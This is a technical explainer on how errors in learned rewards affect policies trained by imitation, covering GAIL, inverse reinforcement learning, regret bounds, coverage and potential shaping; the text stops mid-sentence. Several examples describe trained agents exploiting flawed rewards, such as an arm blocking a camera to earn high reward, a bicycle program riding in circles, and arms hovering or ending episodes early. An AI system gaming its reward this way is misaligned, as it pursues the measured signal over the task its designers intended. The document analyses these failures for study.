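# How errors in a learned reward affect policies trained by imitation

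## What is a learned reward, and in what ways can it be wrong?

In imitation learning, a program learns a behaviour from demonstrations, which are examples of someone or something else performing it. The source of the demonstrations is called the expert, whether or not it performs well. It may be a person steering a robot by remote control, a driver whose car records the steering, or another program. Some imitation methods copy the expert's actions directly. Many others first use the demonstrations to infer a reward function, called the learned reward, which gives a number for how desirable each action is in each situation. They then train the program to collect as much of this reward as it can. The learned reward is almost never exactly right, and its errors can ruin the resulting behaviour or have no effect on it.

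### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Suppose a robot arm must stack a red cube on a blue one. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ (the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cubes) and the arm takes an action $a$ (a command to its motors). The world then moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on the current state and action. The process also includes a reward function $r(s,a)$, which here could be 1 for every step at which the red cube rests on the blue one and 0 otherwise. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

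A policy's return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, an arm that completes the stack at step 50 and leaves it standing earns a return of about 60.5, while an arm that needs 100 steps earns about 36.6.

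The theory of reward errors mostly uses a second form of the same quantity, based on the policy's occupancy measure. This measure records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, discounted over time. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) defines it as $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$, and the return is then $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. In the example, 60.5 is the discounted amount of time that the faster arm spends with the cubes stacked. Because the return is weighted by occupancy, an error in the reward at one state changes a policy's return in proportion to how often the policy visits that state, and bounds on the damage from a wrong reward start from this fact.

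The true reward is the one by which someone will judge the finished policy. The learner usually has no access to it.

### Behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

Behaviour cloning does not use a reward. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output, and adjusts the policy to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. Training needs only these pairs of states and actions, so it happens without moving the arm.

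Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the version that both Ho and Ermon and Gleave and Toyer adopt, the learner looks for the reward $r$ that makes the following gap as small as possible:

$$\max_\pi \big( H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the return of $\pi$ under $r$, and $H(\pi)$ is a bonus for randomness, which lets the method treat the expert's lapses as random mistakes. The method looks for a reward under which even the best alternative policy has little advantage over the expert. Classic algorithms start with an initial reward, train a policy on it, compare the policy with the demonstrations, adjust the reward, and repeat. Each repetition requires a full run of reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial and error,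 so these algorithms need a lot of computation.

Adversarial imitation shortens it. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier $D$ to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. The classifier maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big) \;+\; \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)\Big)$$

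and the policy receives the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is close to 0 where the classifier is sure that it sees the learner and large where the behaviour looks like the expert's. Each round consists of a batch of fresh attempts by the learner, one small update of the classifier and one small update of the policy. Many implementations swap the labels, so that $D$ is high on the expert and the reward becomes $-\log(1-D)$. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use this convention, with a classifier that sees only states.

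GAIL's reward measures where the learner still differs from the expert. For a given policy, the best possible classifier is $D = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$, so the reward equals $\log(1 + \rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$, which depends on the learner as much as on the expert. Once the two occupancy measures agree, $D$ is one half and the reward is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every state-action pair the policy visits, whether the arm is holding a finished stack or still reaching for the cube. Because the reward does not describe the task, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count GAIL fully as IRL.

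### Why infer a reward when the actions are there to copy?

The standard reason for learning a reward instead of cloning the expert is that a cloned policy's errors compound. A cloned policy trains only on states the expert visited. When it makes a mistake, such as the slightly misaligned grasp that *Physical AI* (2026) gives as an example, it lands in a state absent from its training data, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose a robot arm has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it spends on average about 37 in unfamiliar states. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be one step. A policy trained on a learned reward practises in the states it reaches itself, and the reward scores those states, so the policy can learn which ones to leave.

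In Ho and Ermon's experiments on a simulated humanoid, behaviour cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task, and GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

Researchers still disagree about how badly errors compound. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem is fairly mild when states and actions are discrete, and changing the training loss may remove it. In continuous control, which includes most robotics, theory shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. *To Distill or Decide*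 (2025) varied the length of simulated tasks from 50 to 450 steps and found that cloning performed much worse on longer tasks, whereas earlier work on similar tasks, with policies able to represent the expert, had found little such effect. This suggests that the more likely cause is a policy that cannot represent the expert, rather than a shortage of demonstrations. An algorithm named DAgger addresses compounding errors without a reward. It runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and retrains on the answers, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, so an expert must be available during training.

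Another reason to learn a reward is that some demonstrations don't include actions. A video of a person stacking cubes shows states but no motor commands, so behaviour cloning has no actions to copy. A reward can still be learned from such data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), for example, learns a cost from state transitions alone.

Another reason to learn a reward is that it can be reused. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first formal treatment in 2000, as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy cloned for one robot arm is of little use to an arm with heavier joints, but a reward for putting the red cube on the blue one should apply to both.

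The right reward can be used to train a good policy in a new environment, but a learned reward may not transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) tested this on small artificial problems with 20 states and 5 actions. It gave each method 100 expert demonstrations and measured the worst loss of return across 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. When the available training dynamics were uniformly diverse, behaviour cloning lost 0.15, less than IRL from a single environment (0.18) or GAIL (0.27), even though both of those could train a new policy for each new environment and the clone could not. On a more uneven collection, the losses were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.96. Only rewards inferred from several different environments clearly beat the clone, with losses of about 0.03 and 0.13 for the best method. These are toy problems, but they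 test the transfer argument directly.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

They failed because demonstrations in one environment determine only part of the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They also characterised the set exactly. If the expert always takes action $a_1$, its policy is optimal for a vector of state rewards $R$ precisely when, for every other action $a$,

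$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the list of returns that the expert can expect from each state, so the condition requires that $a_1$ lead on average to states at least as good as those that any other action leads to. It rules out many rewards, but a reward of zero everywhere always passes, since under it every policy is optimal.

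Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change any decision, and neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state. If $\Phi$ is the closeness of the gripper to the red cube, the new reward adds a bonus for approaching the cube and a penalty for retreating. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A learned reward can therefore differ from the true one at nearly every state and still rank policies correctly.

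Other differences matter a great deal, and the demonstrations may not reveal them. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards that fit the data equally well can make different actions optimal in states the expert never visited. Suppose the true reward subtracts ten points for sweeping an object off the table and a learned reward subtracts nothing. If the expert always had a clear path to the blue cube, both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. But if a green cube is in the way, a policy trained on the learned reward may knock it to the floor to save time.

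Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more demonstrations of the same kind do not help. For experts whose policies include the randomness bonus above, it does help to observe the same expert under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Without such data, IRL algorithms use a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred small rewards that separate the expert's policy sharply from the alternatives. Such a rule makes the problem solvable but adds no information about what the expert wanted.

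Whether this is a defect depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate the expert does not need the expert's real preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation.

### Where the errors come from

The correct reward would remain ambiguous even with unlimited, flawless data and a perfect model of how the expert acts. Actual reward learners have neither, which adds several kinds of error.

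The simplest reason a learned reward can be wrong is too little data. In a large environment, a handful of demonstrations misses nearly all the states the expert might visit, and Ho and Ermon note that a learner that matched the sample exactly would avoid those states only because they were missing from it. A reward model trained on human ratings has the same problem, since the ratings cover a small part of the state space and the model must extrapolate to the rest. Even a large dataset can lack variation in one respect. If a blue cube sits in the same place in every demonstration, a reward for "on the blue cube" and a reward for "at this spot" fit the data equally well.

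The reward class may also be too narrow, so that no reward the learner can represent agrees with the true one. Older methods build the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features. If the features for the stacking task include each cube's height but not the horizontal distance between cubes, no choice of weights can express "on top of". Ho and Ermon tested two such methods on a simulated four-legged walker, and both produced policies that consistently did worse than choosing actions at random.

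IRL also depends on a model of how the expert's behaviour relates to its goals, and that model may be wrong. Most algorithms assume that the expert acts near-optimally, with some random noise. But people are averse to risk and do not discount the future according to the standard formula, and Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such mismatches. If an operator moves the arm slowly because the controls lag, an algorithm that does not account for the lag will infer that the operator values slowness.

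When people label states or attempts as successes or failures, some labels will be wrong, which is called label noise. For example, an annotator can produce a false positive by mistaking a camera image of a red cube behind a blue one for a finished stack, or a false negative by overlooking a brief success.

Unlabelled contamination resembles the false negative but can occur without annotator error. Many methods treat the expert's data as examples of success and everything else as examples of failure. GAIL, for example, treats the learner's own attempts as failures. This is nearly correct early in training, when most attempts fail. Later, the arm begins to stack the cubes, but the classifier is still trained to label the finished stacks as failures because they came from the learner. Xu and Denil address this with positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the attempts as an unknown mixture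 of successes and failures.

Finally, a reward can rest on features that merely accompany success, such as the lighting on the day of the recordings or the shape of another object on the table. Xu and Denil observed this in a simulated task in which an arm lifts a toy banana. As GAIL's training went on, the classifier kept scoring the demonstrations in its training set as successes, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings.

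A policy can also fall short for reasons other than a wrong reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a shortage of demonstrations, imperfect optimisation, and cases where the learner cannot do what the expert does. A better reward would not fix the last problem, which arises, for example, when a self-driving car cannot read a traffic officer's hand signals.

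### Three ways of training on a learned reward

The same error in a learned reward can barely affect the policy under one training procedure and ruin it under another, so any claim about robustness to reward errors has to specify the procedure.

In GAIL and similar methods, the reward changes along with the policy. If the classifier overrates a useless position of the arm, the policy drifts towards it. Those visits then enter the classifier's data as the learner's behaviour, which lowers the reward there. This process tends to correct overrated states but not underrated successes, because as the policy improves, more successes enter the data as the learner's behaviour.

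A learned reward that stays fixed while a policy trains on it has no such correction. If the policy can also try new behaviour in the environment, reinforcement learning searches efficiently for states whose learned reward is too high. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on reward-labelled states from the stacking task, then trained an arm on the model's output. The arm learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, because the model gave high rewards to unfamiliar images and had no labelled examples of them to correct the error.

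The remaining arrangement, offline reinforcement learning, also fixes the reward but trains the policy only on a stored dataset. The policy cannot discover through practice that blocking the camera gets a high reward. Most offline algorithms are also pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to behaviour outside the data. The harm a wrong reward can do therefore depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the dataset includes the states and actions that good and bad policies would visit. If every recording shows an arm performing its task competently, even a badly wrong reward can steer training towards only a few bad policies.

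## How much can an error in the reward cost the policy?

Suppose we train a policy $\hat\pi$ on a fixed learned reward $\hat r$ until no other policy scores higher on it, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $G_r(\pi^*) - G_r(\hat\pi)$, where $G$ is the return and its subscript indicates which reward is summed, here the true reward $r$. With a few lines of algebra, we can derive which errors in $\hat r$ can contribute to this regret.

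### Splitting the regret

Adding and subtracting the learned returns of both policies gives

$$G_r(\pi^*) - G_r(\hat\pi) = \big[G_r(\pi^*) - G_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[G_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - G_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[G_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - G_r(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest return under $\hat r$. Dropping it and writing the returns as sums over occupancy measures leaves

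$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\big(r-\hat r\big)(s,a)}_{\text{expert-side error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\,\big(\hat r-r\big)(s,a)}_{\text{learner-side error}}$$

The expert-side error measures how much the learned reward undervalues what the best policy does, and the learner-side error measures how much it overvalues what the trained policy does. Errors in states that neither policy visits don't affect the bound. Because both errors are signed, the bound gets smaller if the learned reward overvalues what the best policy does.

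The same derivation works with any comparison policy in place of $\pi^*$. If the comparison policy is the expert, the inequality bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the expert, which is usually what matters in imitation learning. The expert-side error then concerns behaviour in the demonstrations, while the learner-side error concerns the behaviour of a policy that did not exist when the reward learner gathered its data. Training also selects that policy for its high learned return, so it favours policies whose behaviour the learned reward overrates.

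This way of splitting regret is standard. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* apply it to both learned dynamics and learned rewards, and add a term for training that stops early. If $\hat\pi$ falls short of the highest learned return by $\delta$, the bound on its regret grows by $\delta$. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) uses the same three parts for a harder problem, where the losses change each round and the learner must keep estimating them.

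### The worst case

If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward at every state and action, the bound becomes very simple. A policy's occupancy measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so neither the expert-side nor the learner-side error can exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret is at most 200 times the largest error in the reward.

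One half of this result is a special case of the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002). For values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* state that a policy's value changes by at most $(\varepsilon_1 + \gamma\varepsilon_2)/(1-\gamma)$ when the rewards are off by $\varepsilon_1$ and the transition probabilities by $\varepsilon_2$. With exact transitions, the bound is $\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$, and it doubles when comparing two policies. Errors in the transitions can have a larger effect. If rewards rather than values are limited to size 1, the bound in *Approximate Planning* grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, since a wrong transition can put the policy in a state that changes all of its remaining return. A similar guarantee holds for errors in a value function, the table or network that predicts future return. Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound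 on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) tightened an earlier result of Bertsekas that small errors in the value function cannot produce arbitrarily bad behaviour.

An example with two loops shows that the regret can be almost 200 times the error in the reward. At the first step, a policy chooses loop A or loop B, and it then receives that loop's reward at every step forever. The true reward per step is 0.55 for A and 0.451 for B. The learned reward is 0.50 for A and 0.501 for B, so it is wrong by 0.05 on each. A policy trained on the learned reward chooses B and gets a true return of 45.1 instead of 55. Its regret is 9.9, and the bound is 10. Moving the two learned rewards closer together, while keeping both errors at 0.05, brings the regret arbitrarily close to the bound, so no better bound can hold if only $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are known.

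The example also shows that an error in the reward causes no regret until it reverses a choice, when regret jumps to the full difference in true reward between the two options. If B's true reward were 0.44, an error of 0.05 on each loop could bring the learned rewards no closer than 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B. The trained policy would still choose A, and its regret would be zero.

### When a tiny average error loses everything

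Researchers usually can't check a learned reward's error at every state and action. They can measure its average error over a dataset, but that average can be very low even when the policy fails completely.

Take two loops again, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Loop A truly pays 0.5 a step, and the learned reward has this exactly right. Loop B truly pays nothing, but the learned reward gives it 0.6. Loop B makes up 0.1% of the training data, so the mean squared error is

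$$0.999 \times 0^2 + 0.001 \times 0.6^2 = 0.00036$$

The mean absolute error is 0.0006, but the trained policy loses the whole attainable return of 50. It chooses loop B, where the true return is 0, because the learned return is 60 on B and 50 on loop A. Substituting the mean error for $\varepsilon$ in the uniform bound would wrongly give a regret of at most 0.12.

The three terms of the decomposition add up to the full 50. The expert-side error is zero because the reward is right on loop A. The learner-side error is 0.6 per step over an effective 100 steps, or 60. The middle bracket, which the bound omits, is $50 - 60 = -10$.

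The reward learner's average error was low despite the problem because loop B is rare in the training data, but the trained policy visits it often. The same reward function has a mean squared error of 0.00036 on the training data, 0.18 on a dataset split evenly between the loops, and 0.36 on the states the trained policy visits. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data wouldn't reveal the problem, since it too would contain one example of loop B in a thousand.

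### Coverage

To turn an average error into a bound on regret, one needs to know how much more often a policy visits some behaviour than the dataset contains it. Multiplying an occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ makes it a probability distribution, $d_\pi = (1-\gamma)\rho_\pi$. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data on which the error was measured, the coverage factor of a policy, also known as its concentrability coefficient, is

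$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

A factor of 1 means that the data match the policy's behaviour exactly, and large factors mean that the policy spends much of its time where the data are thin. Since $d_\pi$ is never more than $C(\pi)$ times $\mu$, a policy's average squared error is at most $C(\pi)$ times the average on the data. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error, so

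$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

In the example, the coverage factor is about 1 for the policy that chooses loop A and 1,000 for the policy that chooses loop B. The bound is about 62, reasonably close to the true loss of 50. To guarantee a learner-side error below 1 with the same data, the mean squared error would have to be under one ten-millionth, 3,600 times smaller than it was. If loop B were missing from the data, the coverage factor for the policy that chooses it would be infinite, and the reward learner could give loop B any value without raising the measured error.

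If the dataset consists of the expert's own demonstrations, the expert's coverage factor is 1, apart from sampling error, and the expert-side error is as easy to control as possible. But the dataset contains little information about states the expert avoids, and the trained policy may end up in those states.

Theorems in this field often assume coverage of a single policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the factor for the best policy alone. It reports that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that offline reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy if the factor is finite, with a number of samples proportional to it, and that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data if the factor is infinite. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) also assumes coverage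 of a single policy.

That assumption covers only $\pi^*$, but the inequality above also needs $C(\hat\pi)$. Offline algorithms can do without $C(\hat\pi)$ because their pessimism keeps the trained policy near the data. Li and colleagues point out that the standard theory also gives these algorithms correct rewards. A policy that isn't kept near the data needs a stronger assumption, since nobody knows in advance which states it will visit. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) assumes a single constant that covers every stationary policy, meaning one whose choices depend only on the current state. It then bounds regret by that constant divided by $1-\gamma$, times the average shortfall of the chosen actions from the best ones. In a large environment where most behaviour never appears in the data, the constant may be enormous or infinite.

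Even with good coverage, squared reward error can be a poor guide to regret. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) inferred a reward from demonstrations in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 actions, then used it to train a policy in a version of the simulator with altered dynamics. With 2,500 demonstration episodes, their standard two-step method had a squared reward error of 5.63 and a regret of 0.171. A variant that corrected the two steps jointly had a squared reward error of 18.62 but a slightly lower regret of 0.168. Hao and colleagues traced the variant's large reward error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action, the baseline from which the method computes the other rewards. The variant also reduced the squared error in estimates of future return from 83.4 to 6.4. This improvement lowered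 regret by less than 2%, presumably because most of the errors it removed had not affected the policy's choices.

### Large errors that cost nothing

Some errors can be as large as one likes without changing any choice. Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, is the best-known case. For a run of $T$ steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the shaped return as

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

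In a run that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only the shift of $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no policy can influence.

In the two-loop example, suppose loop B has a potential of 1,000 and everything else has a potential of zero. The shaped reward is then 990 too high for entering loop B and 10 too low for every later step there. The later errors have a discounted sum of exactly $-990$, which cancels the first error and leaves the return on loop B correct. The policy therefore chooses as it would with the true reward, even though the uniform bound, with $\varepsilon = 990$, would allow a regret of 198,000.

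The original decomposition does much better than that because it keeps the signs of the errors. Shaping makes the expert-side error $\Phi(s_0)$ and the learner-side error $-\Phi(s_0)$, so they cancel. They stop cancelling only if we replace them with their absolute values or squares, as every bound based on $\varepsilon$ or mean squared error does.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) made this result central to reward design, although the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the underlying transformation to earlier work, including a 1975 paper by Porteus. Ng and colleagues were responding to failures of hand-made bonuses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts one such failure, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress.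 The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that approached the goal. A potential-based bonus would have penalized it on the part that led away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward certain to preserve the best policies when neither the dynamics nor the true reward is known. For known dynamics, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when one can be converted into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected reward unchanged. For example, if releasing a cube leaves it balanced half the time, a reward of 1 for a balanced cube and 0 for a fallen one is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for either outcome. This equivalence would fail on an arm with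 a steadier grip, whereas potential shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics.

Shaping can change which policy is learned if training uses a different discount factor from the one the shaping was designed for. If the policy in the loop example trained with a discount of 0.9 on the reward shaped for 0.99, the later penalties on loop B would add up to only $-90$. That wouldn't offset the reward of 990 for entering, so the policy would learn to enter the loop.

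Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is the other familiar harmless change. With $\hat r = c\,r$, the expert-side and learner-side errors add up to $(1-c)$ times the regret, so the decomposition bounds the regret by $(1-c)$ times itself. The regret must therefore be zero when $c$ is positive. If $c$ is negative, the bound holds for any regret, and training would produce the worst behaviour available.

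The size of an error in the reward is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the policy, since large errors can be harmless and small ones serious. Skalse and Abate note that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number can give two rewards that are arbitrarily close but rank policies in opposite orders. An error has to be compared with the differences in return that the reward is meant to express. Distance measures designed for this purpose first remove the effects of shaping and scale from the reward functions.

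Scaling the reward does change the policy if the algorithm adds a fixed-size bonus for randomness, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. Dividing every reward by 100 makes the bonus 100 times as large relative to the reward, so the policy acts more randomly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, even with this bonus, shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the probabilities of choosing them don't change.

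### Constants, and episodes that can end

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward does not change how policies rank if the task never ends or has a fixed number of steps, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. In a task that never ends, that amount is $c/(1-\gamma)$. Hao and colleagues add a constant on purpose because their method needs nonnegative rewards, and this does not affect the resulting policy.

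A constant offset in the reward can change which policy is best when the policy can influence how long an episode lasts, because each extra step adds the offset again. The offset corresponds to potential shaping with the same potential in every state, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping preserves the best policy only if the potential is zero in terminal states, where episodes end.

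Suppose a robot arm receives a true reward of 1 for completing a stack, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, completing the stack on the tenth step is worth 0.91. If 0.02 is added to every reward, completing the stack is worth 1.10, but hovering over the table forever is worth 2. Any offset above about 0.0101 is enough to make the arm hover, however quickly it could finish. A negative offset can make the arm end the episode early instead. With an offset of $-0.02$, completing the stack in 100 steps is worth $-0.90$. If the episode also ends when a cube falls off the table, knocking one off at once is worth $-0.02$.

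In adversarial imitation, the reward formula itself can bias the policy. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use the version of GAIL in which $D$ is high on the expert and the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. The classifier never scores anything after an episode ends, so the reward from then on is implicitly zero. The policy therefore gains by staying in the episode, whatever the classifier has learned.

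In their illustration, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. Another policy returns from the middle to the start once before finishing. If the classifier distinguishes these two policies as well as possible, $D$ is one half on the step from start to middle, two thirds on the step to the goal, and zero on the step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and natural logarithms, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The classifier identifies the step back with certainty as not the expert's, but that step carries no penalty and lets the policy collect the reward for the first step again. GAIL's continual updates can lower the reward for states the learner visits too often, but they can't push it below zero, so they never penalise delay itself.

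Kostrikov and colleagues tested the always-positive reward on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, it failed completely. The alternative formula $\log D$ is always negative, which suits tasks that should end quickly but leads the learner to end episodes early in tasks where the expert's skill is to keep going. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. But early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so nearly every reward is negative and the learner often ends its episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

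They fix this by treating the end of an episode as a state that continues forever, which the classifier scores in both the expert's runs and the learner's. Every run then has the same infinite length, so constants in the reward are harmless. On the block tasks, the corrected method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes changing the reward formula instead to solve the same problem.

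A built-in offset can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays upright. They replaced GAIL's classifier with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, so the reward was a positive constant and the method used no demonstrations. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning. On a task like this, a good score is weak evidence that the reward learner has learned anything, unless someone compares it with the score the same algorithm gets with a constant reward.

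## When can a policy match the expert without the right reward?

The bounds above apply to a policy that maximises one fixed learned reward, so they depend on how accurate that reward is in the states the policy visits. Apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, instead looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in some class. If the true reward belongs to that class, such a policy does about as well as the expert under it, even if the true reward is never identified.

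### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could write down the right weights.

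A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features along its runs:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the true return of $\pi$ is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Suppose a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then

$$|G_r(\pi_E) - G_r(\pi)| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi))| \le \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

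The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has length at most 1. The proof uses nothing about $w^*$ except its length, so it works for every weight vector in the class and doesn't require estimating the weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a practical reformulation of IRL, in which the learner looks for a policy that matches the expert's features instead of looking for $w^*$.

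Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes weights only to decide which policy to train next. It starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights of length 1 or less give the expert an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ over every collected policy. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. To run the mixture, the robot picks one of the policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

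Suppose a robot arm sorts cubes next to a person. One feature is 1 when the arm is carrying a cube, and the other is 1 when the arm is clear of the person's hands. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each feature has a discounted sum of at most 100. The true reward weights are 0.2 for carrying and 0.8 for keeping clear. The arm can learn to hang back or to rush.

| Policy | Carrying | Keeping clear | True return | Return under learned weights |
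|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang back | 20 | 100 | 84 | −68 |
| Rush | 80 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Expert | 50 | 60 | 58 | −18 |
| Even mixture of hanging back and rushing | 50 | 60 | 58 | −18 |

The algorithm starts with the policy of hanging back. The expert's features differ from that policy's by $(30, -40)$, so the weights that most favour the expert are $(0.6, -0.8)$. These weights penalise the arm for keeping clear of the person, so the more important feature has the wrong sign. The best policy under these weights is to rush. An even mixture of hanging back and rushing matches the expert on both features, so the algorithm stops, and the mixture earns the expert's true return of 58. A policy trained only to maximise the learned reward would rush every time and earn 32.

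The match holds only on average. The expert may have worked at a moderate distance in every run, while the mixture rushes past the person in half of its runs. The person would probably notice the difference, even though any reward that is linear in these two features gives the expert and the mixture the same average reward.

The learner also has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

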